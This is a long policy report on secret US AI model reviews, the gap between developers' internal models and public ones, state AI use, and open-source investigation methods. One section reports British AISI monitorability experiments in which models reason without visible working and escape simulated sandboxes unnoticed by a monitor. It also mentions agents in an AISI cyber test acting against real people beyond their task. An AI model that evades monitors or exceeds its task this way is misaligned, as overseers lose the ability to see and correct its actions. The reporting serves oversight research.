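On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with selected companies. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. Companies that were not invited did not know what the framework contained, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

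In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports their complaint that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. Smaller companies and developers of open-weight models were largely absent from the briefings, so they cannot plan for a review whose terms they have never seen. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic unknowns, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

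### What Britain publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has no direct regulatory powers either. It has tested more than 30 frontier systems, often before release, and regularly reports results. On 2 December 2026 it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) and a technical paper by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. Both are about whether a monitor, usually another AI model, can catch an AI agent doing something it shouldn't. Monitors can read the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Taylor and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

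The Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes the main experiments. In one, the institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. If a model can do this much reasoning without writing it down, a monitor may have little to read.

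In another experiment, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

The 45% counts only the runs in which Mythos 5.2 tried. It refused in 64% of runs, and 45% of the remainder is about 16% of all runs. The institute had also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Readers can work all this out because the institute published the refusals, whereas the fictional company Tarn hid its discarded trials, so its readers could not do the same.

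Even so, the institute does not publish everything. It identified the newest model it tested only by the code name DERWENT. That model escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, so its developer's name would presumably be useful to a business choosing an AI supplier. The institute did not explain in its report why it left out the name, but it needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, which gives it a reason to respect their wishes.

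The institute has also published embarrassing news about itself. In August it disclosed that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests had taken sustained action against real people, although this was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes the controls it added before resuming most of its work.

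### Who can see the assessments?

Congress is not guaranteed to see the American assessments, because the order does not require agencies to report test results to any committee. Committees can ask for classified briefings or subpoena documents, but they first have to know that there is something to ask about. Several senators have written to the administration with questions about the framework. A legislator who relies on an agency's own account of its tests is in the weak position Lupia and McCubbins described, where the agent decides what to reveal. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to hold hearings and to require disclosure whenever the government restricts a model.

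Courts learn even less, unless somebody sues. By its own terms, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit system, because the order rests on no statute that would authorise one. That offers some protection against formal licensing but little against informal pressure. A company that agrees to a request leaves a judge little to review, and an assessment that leads to a private agreement may never come before a court.

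Foreign governments differ widely in their chances of learning about AI models. CAISI and AISI have agreed to share research and test models together, and AISI has separate agreements to collaborate with Germany and Australia. Yet nobody outside the US framework knows whether a foreign government can be a "trusted partner". When Axios asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not reply. Read literally, the June directive on foreign nationals would have shut out British government testers too.

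The EU relies on law instead of voluntary access. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. RUSI contrasts these published powers with an unpublished American threshold, but adds that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. Companies may therefore share less with a body that can punish them than with an institute that can only advise them. Most of the world's governments have neither a testing institute of this kind nor a law that frontier developers need to worry about, so they depend on whatever others publish.

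### Dependence on developers

A testing agency can examine an unreleased model only if the developer provides it. The Congressional Research Service warns that the American procedure will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. A month of testing also may not reveal everything the developer knows about its model, such as how staff have used it and what went wrong in training.

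Agencies depend on companies for expertise as well. CAISI has about $15 million this year, part of it a loan. Britain's AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer. The difference seems to affect what they find. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This evidence is not conclusive, because CAISI may have found flaws and reported them privately.

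CAISI has excellent staff, including Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. But recruiting from the industry a government oversees can cause problems. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes the decision partly to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

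Developers also need the government, so they may well hand over models that no law obliges them to share. RUSI observes that early cooperation may help a company win contracts, and that a company the Pentagon has already labelled a supply-chain risk has little room to refuse a request. The terms of access then depend on each company's relations with the administration in office.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Each review would take somewhat more time and money, and the assessors would depend on the Defense Department rather than on developers, but a second set of experts could tell the NSA if it had made a mistake.

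### Secrecy and accountability

The security case for secrecy is easiest to accept for the tests themselves. A detailed account of how a model broke into a system could help an attacker do the same. Developers could also train their models on published test questions, and the scores would mean little. Companies may share more with officials who can promise confidentiality. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) presents the government's "early look" as a way to learn of security risks in time. But the Congressional Research Service notes that federal systems holding sensitive details about every leading model would be an attractive target for spies.

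There is a reasonable argument for keeping the threshold secret as well, because a developer that knew the exact passing score might adjust a model to fall just below it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* shows how this can happen with thresholds based on computing power, which developers can bypass with later training that adds little computation. It proposes treating any threshold as a first screen and adding other checks, including tests for dangerous capabilities and for changes made after training. These checks would make a published threshold much harder to exploit.

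The British report makes it harder to defend keeping all test results secret. AISI published how often a model escaped from a sandbox without publishing instructions for doing so, and it could do the same for many cyber tests. Some results may be too dangerous to publish even in summary, but that is a reason to withhold only those results.

The case for hiding the framework is the weakest, because its nondisclosure terms and criteria for trusted partners contain no attack methods. Classifying the details of the procedure can hide them even from people whose work it affects, since most staff at AI companies have no security clearance, as a critic quoted in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* points out.

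The Center for American Progress imagines a president naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has tried this. Under the present arrangement, though, the Democrats might not learn that they were excluded, and they would have no published criteria to show that the decision was improper.

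## How far ahead are the AI tools of developers and states?

Under the American review procedure, officials and trusted partners can use a new model before everyone else, and the developer's staff have usually had it for even longer. The model access gap is the difference between the models, settings and computing power available to a developer's staff and those available to outsiders. In spring 2026 the public was at least nine weeks behind Anthropic's staff, and people who relied on open-weight models were some months further behind. The gap has probably grown since, though much of the evidence comes from inside the companies.

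The gap has five main causes. A developer may never release a model, release it late, add safeguards that make the public version less useful, or charge more than outsiders can pay. Its staff may also have better methods for using the same model.

### Models that stay inside

Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*, agreed that the software industry needed time to prepare. Members could use the model to look for weaknesses in their own products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). The launch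 partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, according to mythos.one, an unofficial guide to the models. None of the launch partners was a news organisation, a court or a human rights group.

That choice made sense for a programme meant to protect important software, but Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and its lead went well beyond hacking. Anthropic reported that it scored 97.6% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad problems, compared with 42.3% for the company's previous frontier model, Opus 4.6. Because the model was also good at breaking into computers, a newspaper could not use it for help with a difficult statistical argument.

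Companies have kept other models internal. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that both companies have unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Axios that many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. One option under debate is to keep future frontier models internal, perhaps letting outsiders benefit through products for science or business. Another is to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

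The sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. But the report is more credible because the companies have already shown some of what these models can do. According to Mills, an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had gone unsolved for more than 150 years. That is good evidence of a large lead in mathematics, but weaker evidence of how well the same model would read contracts or check a minister's statement.

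### Late release

Anthropic released Fable 5, a model at the level of Mythos Preview, on 9 June, 63 days after the April announcement. Fable 5 is the general-use version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as an upgrade to Mythos Preview. It was withdrawn three days later under the government's directive. The public was at least nine weeks behind Anthropic's staff, who had Mythos Preview before the company announced it.

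Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. This pause is open-ended. It is separate from the six-week delay, which applies to training the next model, as Ortutay (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, treats the two as one decision.

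A pause on release widens the access gap, since staff can keep using models that customers cannot buy. A delay in training has the opposite effect because it holds staff back as well. Anthropic also said it had limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, which narrowed the gap for a time.

Amodei (2026) goes further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for legal "speed limits" on the use of AI to build better AI. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary 14-day wait. If companies released their models within the waiting period, outside researchers could start using them for AI research no later than the companies' own researchers. But the rule covers only that use, so staff could still use the new model from its first day for anything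 else, including preparing the company's answer to an investigation.

### Safeguards and prices

Sometimes outsiders have the same model as insiders but with more restrictions. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. Fable, which Anthropic released on 1 September, declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to one of the company's Opus models. Vetted defenders and researchers can use Mythos, which has looser safeguards.

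These restrictions cause the most trouble when the evidence looks dangerous. The journalist in the Tarn example has to sort through 500 conversations about biological weapons, and Fable might well refuse the job or hand it to a weaker model. Some outside researchers have complained that Fable blocked them when they were only reviewing documents, while others have used it to study unusual neural networks without any refusals.

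Developers can run their models without the filters applied to the public versions. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without these filters to test before release. The public does not know how many OpenAI employees can use such a version in their ordinary work.

The price of AI tools is a fairly small obstacle, at least for reading documents. Anthropic reportedly charged Glasswing members $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview, which Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview* puts at five times the price of Opus 4.7. Fable 5.1 is cheaper, at $10 and $50. Using it to read the 66 million tokens returned by the search of the tobacco archive once would cost about $660, which a local newspaper could afford. The documents would have to be split into at least 66 batches, because Fable 5.1 can take in only a million tokens at a time.

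Costs rise quickly when many agents work on a problem for a long time. If an investigator ran 1,200 agents, the number involved in the Hugging Face attack, and each wrote 10 million tokens, the output alone would cost $600,000 at Fable 5.1's list price. A developer doing the same work pays for chips and electricity and loses any revenue from selling that capacity, but it does not pay its own markup. Companies also limit how fast customers can send requests, so an outsider with the money may still be unable to work at that scale.

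Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AISI estimated the cost of a test in which a model uses 100 million tokens to attack a simulated company network. The cost was about $85 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight. The cheapest model also got less far into the network.

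### Drawing out more capability

Two people can use the same model and get very different results. One may have fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular kind of task), used better software to connect it to tools, or let it work for longer.

*Time horizon* is a common way to measure the difference. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. When the researchers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens, the horizon rose to 10.5 hours. They also found that the horizons of recent models doubled every 5.7 months. At that rate, getting the same gain from newer models instead of a bigger budget would take about ten months.

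An outsider with enough money could have bought most of that improvement, but fine-tuning is harder to buy. A developer's staff can fine-tune any model they have, while customers can fine-tune a closed model only if the company offers the service. Users of open-weight models can fine-tune them freely, but they start from a weaker model and lack the developer's records of how millions of people use its models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback.

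This cause probably matters less for oversight than the others. Developers concentrate on getting good code and research out of their models, and nobody has shown that they have special methods for tasks such as analysing procurement records.

### Why a lag in months misleads

People usually describe the access gap in months, which is easy to understand but doesn't show how large the gap in capability is. If a measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months leaves outsiders behind by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) on that measure.

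*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months. At that rate, a three-month lag gives insiders a model that can handle tasks about 1.7 times (2^(3/4)) as long as the public's model can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lag would mean a factor of about 2.8 (2^(3/2)). With a doubling time of eight months, which AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave for some capabilities, the factor would be about 1.3. If progress accelerated, the public would therefore fall further behind even with a constant three-month release lag.

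*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) described a sharp acceleration in AI progress beginning around the summer. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study in November suggested AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If AI doubled the pace across the whole frontier, a doubling time of four months would fall to two. The redactions make METR's estimate hard for outsiders to check.

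The formula measures how far apart two models are, but not whether the gap matters for a particular job. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies it to METR's data and finds that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of task that closed models can do doubles every 5.5 months, so they can do tasks 1.74 times as long. If the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, an open one can do a task of about seven hours at the same success rate. Either model should be able to do a job that would take a person an afternoon, but on a ten-hour job the closed model has a fair chance of finishing and the open one will probably fail.

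The same ratio between two time horizons can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

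The doubling time seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would put the factor for a three-month lag between 1.6 and 1.8. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would affect old and new models alike, so it would largely cancel out when they are compared.

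A bigger problem is that time horizons mostly measure work that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added more open-ended tasks. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Another research group, Epoch AI, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate that work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Deciding whether a leaked memo proves wrongdoing is closer to these tasks than to debugging software, so insiders' lead in oversight work may be smaller than their lead in coding. However, both groups tested publicly available models, and nobody outside the companies knows how much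 better the internal ones would do.

### A forecast of the gap

In mid-2026 an outside researcher used a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project, a group that predicts AI progress, to estimate how much a constant lag might disadvantage outsiders. The table gives the *uplift* from AI, which is how many times faster software research and development would go with AI than without it. These figures are forecasts, not measurements.

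| Date and forecast level of AI | Developer's staff | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8 times | 2 times (a guess) | 1.5 times (a guess) |
| February 2029: AI outperforms top experts | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

In the calculation, outsiders have the uplift that the staff had three or six months earlier. With a three-month lag, outsiders in May 2029 have the 84-fold uplift that the staff had in February. The staff's own uplift is by then 1,700-fold, about 20 times as large. In June 2028, with the same lag, it was only 1.4 times as large as the outsiders' uplift.

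Almost all of that change comes from the assumption that AI will increasingly do AI research and so speed up its own improvement. Going from 84 to 1,700 in three months means doubling about every three weeks, a rate unlike anything in the historical record. The forecast may understate the gap because it also assumes that outsiders get the developer's full model after the delay, with no extra safeguards and enough computing power to use it. But AI probably helps with software more than with most other work, so a lawyer or journalist three months behind would lose less than the table implies. The point about acceleration does not depend on the forecast's dates, which deserve little weight.

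Lifland (2026), from the same forecasting group, projects in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on internal use would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day period would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively, if the company kept to the rule throughout. The estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that even a short period of exclusive use could be valuable to a developer.

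### Is the gap growing?

The best evidence for a short lag comes from comparisons between open-weight models and the closed models that anyone can buy. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes each major open-weight model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

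These figures grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, compared with 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Raschka's numbers show no clear trend towards a longer lag. Averages for 2026 are similar, and Epoch AI puts the lag at four months on its own index of capabilities. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models are catching up, because their time horizons have doubled every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5.

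Open-weight models look worse on other tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely explanation is that developers train, deliberately or not, on questions published online. The longer figure is probably the better guide for anyone choosing a model for an unfamiliar investigation.

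In cybersecurity, AISI estimated that the lag of open-weight models had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. It warned that this might not last, because these models had not yet matched the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. In October, Barry estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best of them were 6 to 7 months behind. The two estimates used different tests, so they do not prove that the lag has grown, but they are what one would expect if open-weight developers were struggling to repeat that jump.

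None of these comparisons includes models that only a developer's staff can use. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If staff get a model two months before the public, and open-weight models trail the public frontier by three months, someone who relies on open weights is five months behind the staff. That is a factor of 2.4 if the doubling time is four months, and 5.7 if it is two months.

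The evidence that this hidden part of the gap is growing consists mainly of the Axios report, Anthropic's pause on release and the results that unreleased models have produced in mathematics. Employees who want their companies to slow down have a reason to emphasise how powerful the models are, and so do companies that want investors. But pausing a release costs money for a company that sells access to its models, so Anthropic's decision is more persuasive than its statements. On balance, users of public models are probably further behind developers' staff than they were a year ago, while users of open-weight models have roughly kept pace with users of public ones. Outsiders cannot reliably measure how far public users are behind staff, because the companies do not publish when their staff start using each model or how it scores at that point.

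### State agencies and bulk data

Executive Order 14409 strengthened what RUSI calls the state's claim to see a model before anyone else. The published procedure is for testing, and outsiders cannot tell from it whether the NSA may also use a covered model to analyse the foreign communications it collects.

State agencies' main advantage over the public is probably their data. An intelligence service can combine phone records, intercepted messages and purchased databases that no journalist could lawfully assemble, and even an ordinary model may find a great deal in them. The public could not repeat the agency's work with an identical model but without the data, so the gap in analysis is hard to separate from the gap in facts.

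The public has occasionally learned about the AI tools that states use. In 2015 *The Intercept* published NSA slides, leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden, about a programme called SKYNET. It applied machine learning to Pakistani mobile phone records to look for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of its top matches was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job involved travelling to meet militants. The case shows that the NSA was analysing bulk data with machine learning more than a decade ago, and that such methods could produce a serious false lead. It is not reliable evidence of what tools the agency uses now.

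A panel advising the US director of national intelligence examined the data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. Its January 2022 report, which the government declassified the next year, concluded that this data now covers nearly everyone and includes sensitive details that agencies could once get only by targeting a particular person. The panel also recommended that the agencies catalogue what they buy, which suggests that they had no complete list.

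Police agencies have had similar trouble keeping track. For a 2021 report on facial recognition, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty of them owned or used the technology. Of the 14 that had used systems belonging to states, cities or companies in criminal investigations, 13 did not know which of these systems their own employees were using. The survey predates today's general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to the scale of police AI in 2026. But it does show that outsiders sometimes lack information because nobody has kept records, rather than because of secrecy.

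### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has given the public a rare view of the terms on which the US military wants to use frontier models. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

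The dispute was partly about what the law already allows. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal. Amodei was concerned about surveillance that is legal. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could combine those scattered records into a detailed account of almost anyone's life. The panel's report on commercial data suggests this concern was reasonable. A promise to obey the law offers limited protection if the law was written before anyone could analyse so many records at once.

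The dispute shows that Pentagon officials were unwilling to let a supplier's contract rule out this use, not that the Pentagon has used Claude or any other model in this way. They could defend that position by arguing that elected governments and courts should set such limits, but legislators and courts can limit only the uses they know about.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Whichever court was right, the government's argument makes sense only if the military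 relies on models that it does not fully control, so the developers are probably ahead of the state, at least in models.

State agencies' lead over the public is much harder to estimate. Outsiders can at least compare developers' release dates and test their released models. Nobody publishes which models run on classified networks, which safeguards they have, which records they search or how often they are wrong, so there is no value of *L* for the formula. *L* could even be negative, because new software for classified networks usually needs security approval, and an analyst may have an older model than the one on a journalist's laptop. An analyst who can search the phone records of millions of people could still learn far more than the journalist.

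## How do open-source investigators check official accounts?

Open-source investigators have shown governments to be wrong about a downed airliner, a detention system and a bombed school, sometimes years before an official inquiry reached the same conclusion. They cannot search phone records as an intelligence agency can, and their work depends on public material. In 2026 American satellite companies cut off much of that material in the Middle East, partly at the US government's request.

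### The method

Investigators need a claim that evidence could disprove. For example, a dated photograph could disprove "the army had no missile launchers in this town on Tuesday", but "the army behaved properly" is too vague to test against a photograph.

Investigators collect everything relevant to the claim, including residents' posts, dashcam videos, company records and satellite images from before and after the event. Posts often disappear, so careful investigators save each file with its web address and time of upload. Many also record a hash, a short code computed from the file that would change if anyone altered the file. The Berkeley Protocol, a guide from the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, recommends such steps so that courts can use the material later.

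The next step is geolocation, which means working out where a camera stood. The investigator lists features that are hard to move, such as a water tower, a bend in the road or a row of pylons, and searches satellite or street-level images for a place with the same arrangement. Thousands of towns have a water tower, but a tower, a bend and three pylons that line up from a single viewpoint are very unlikely to occur twice.

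Fixing the time is often harder. A file's metadata may record when someone made it, but most social media sites remove this information and anyone can edit it. The time of upload at least gives a latest possible time. Investigators can narrow it down with shadows. If an upright object of height *H* casts a shadow of length *L* on level ground, the sun's elevation *h* is given by tan *h* = *H*/*L*. Only the ratio matters, so the investigator need not know how tall the object is. The elevation also depends on the latitude φ, the sun's declination δ (its angle north or south of the equator, which changes with the date) and the hour angle ω, which is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon:

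sin *h* = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos ω

Suppose a pole at latitude 27° north casts a shadow as long as the pole itself at the end of February. The sun's elevation is 45°, its declination is about −8°, and the formula gives an hour angle of about 29°. The picture was therefore taken just under two hours before or after solar noon, and the direction of the shadow shows which. Free websites do the calculation. The method works badly on sloping ground, and the investigator usually has to know the date already.

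Investigators identify a weapon or vehicle by comparing its shape, markings and damage with reference pictures. They then check whether independent sources agree, such as two strangers who filmed the same lorry from different streets. A video counts as one source however many people repost it. Finally, investigators publish the evidence and their reasoning so that readers can repeat the work and find any mistakes.

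### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died. Four days later Russia's defence ministry blamed Ukraine. It said Ukrainian Buk launchers (tracked vehicles that fire anti-aircraft missiles) had been nearby and a Ukrainian warplane had approached the airliner.

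Ukraine published a video of a lorry carrying a Buk launcher with a missile missing. The ministry said it was filmed in Krasnoarmiisk, a town under Ukrainian control, and cited an address on a roadside billboard. Open-source investigators matched the billboard and its surroundings to a junction in separatist-held Luhansk.

Other people had photographed or filmed a launcher in several separatist-held towns on the day of the crash. Bellingcat, an investigative group founded that month, helped put these pictures in order. Shadows in one from Torez indicated that the launcher was there around midday, a few hours before the crash at 16:20.

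The launcher had probably come from Russia. In June, Russians had posted videos of a military convoy driving from Kursk towards the Ukrainian border, and one of its Buks closely resembled the launcher in Ukraine. Both had a side number that began with 3 and ended with 2, with the middle digit worn away. Many launchers might share two digits, so Bellingcat also compared white markings, the mix of wheel types, and dents and tears in the rubber skirt above the tracks. In November 2014 it concluded that the launcher belonged to Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade.

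The international criminal investigation named the same brigade in May 2018, three and a half years later. The investigators had intercepted calls, missile fragments and witnesses that Bellingcat did not have, so their conclusion does much more than repeat Bellingcat's, though it isn't fully independent because they used many of the same public pictures. The Dutch Safety Board had already established in 2015 that a Buk missile brought down the plane. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder in their absence, but Russia still denies responsibility.

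US secretary of state John Kerry said within days of the MH17 crash that American systems had picked up the missile launch, but the government never published the images. The public could check a driver's dashcam footage but not Kerry's claim.

### The detention compounds in Xinjiang

China's government at first denied that it was holding Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in Xinjiang. It then described the camps as vocational training centres, and in December 2019 a senior official said that all the trainees had graduated. In August 2020 the investigators Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek reported in BuzzFeed News that the government had been building a huge network of permanent detention compounds.

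They found many of the compounds because someone had tried to hide them. Online maps consist of small square images called tiles. When Killing looked up known camps on the Chinese service Baidu Maps, plain grey tiles replaced the satellite picture at certain zoom levels. These tiles differed from the ones Baidu showed where it had no picture, so they seemed deliberate.

Baidu had blanked about five million tiles in Xinjiang, and many of them covered military bases, power stations and other sites unrelated to the camps. The team assumed that a large camp would need to be near a town and a main road, which left about 50,000 locations. It then searched other companies' uncensored satellite images of these locations for thick perimeter walls, guard towers and fenced yards. Older images showed when construction had begun.

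The team counted 428 sites with the features of prisons or detention centres, including 268 compounds built since 2017. Government documents, academic research or journalists' visits corroborated 92 of the 268, but the team identified the other 176 from satellite images alone. A compound with watchtowers might be an ordinary prison, and an image cannot show why its inmates are there. In interviews, 28 former detainees helped answer that question, though they could describe only the places where they had been held.

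Later evidence confirmed the detention system as a whole more firmly than it confirmed what each building was used for. In May 2022 news organisations published the Xinjiang Police Files, photographs and internal documents that a hacker had taken from police computers. That August the UN human rights office reported large-scale arbitrary detention in Xinjiang and said it might amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects these conclusions.

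### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab, killing about 175 people, most of them children. President Trump denied that the United States was involved. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the strike was under investigation and that open source was "not the place" to establish what had happened.

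Foreign reporters could not reach the site, so several news organisations used high-resolution images from Planet Labs, a Californian company that photographs most of the world's land about once a day. BBC journalists saw multiple strikes on the school and the military base beside it. The pattern of damage suggested a precision weapon but could not show who had fired it.

Bellingcat compared footage of the Minab strike with footage of a Tomahawk cruise missile over Tehran and found that the weapons matched. Of the two countries bombing Iran, the United States and Israel, only the United States has Tomahawks, so journalists concluded that it was probably responsible.

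By early April, many news organisations had reported that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion. But Hegseth told Congress in May that the strike was still under investigation, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026). The confirmation therefore comes from press reports of an official finding, which the Pentagon has not published. The images also cannot show why the missile hit a school. If officers relied on an old map or misread a target list, the evidence is in military records, and someone with the power to demand those records will have to examine them.

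### False identifications in Boston

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured hundreds. Many enthusiastic volunteers on Reddit and 4chan tried to identify the bombers by pooling large numbers of spectators' photographs and circling people with backpacks who seemed to be behaving oddly. On 18 April the *New York Post* put two of these people, a teenage runner and a friend, on its front page under the headline "Bag Men", though neither was involved in the attack.

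The FBI published pictures of the real suspects later that day. Some Reddit users decided that one of them looked like a university student who had been missing for a month. Overnight, many people repeated a false report that the police had named the student over their radio, and the student's family received a great deal of abuse. The suspects were two brothers whom the crowd had not identified. The missing student was found dead a few days later, and Reddit's general manager apologised to the family.

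The volunteers had started with a vague description, a suspicious-looking person with a bag, and looked for people who fitted it. Suppose the photographs showed the two bombers and 5,000 innocent people with bags, and the volunteers found both bombers and only 1% of the innocent people suspicious. They would have accused 52 people, 50 of them wrongly. More photographs would have produced more false suspects. The torn skirt mattered because Bellingcat could have misidentified the launcher in the same way if it had relied only on the two visible digits.

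The FBI also had better evidence. It said its footage showed one of the men putting down a backpack at the site of the second explosion, which is far more informative than an odd expression in a crowd. The volunteers didn't know about this footage when they began accusing people, but even if they had, they should not have published a name based on a resemblance and an unverified rumour.

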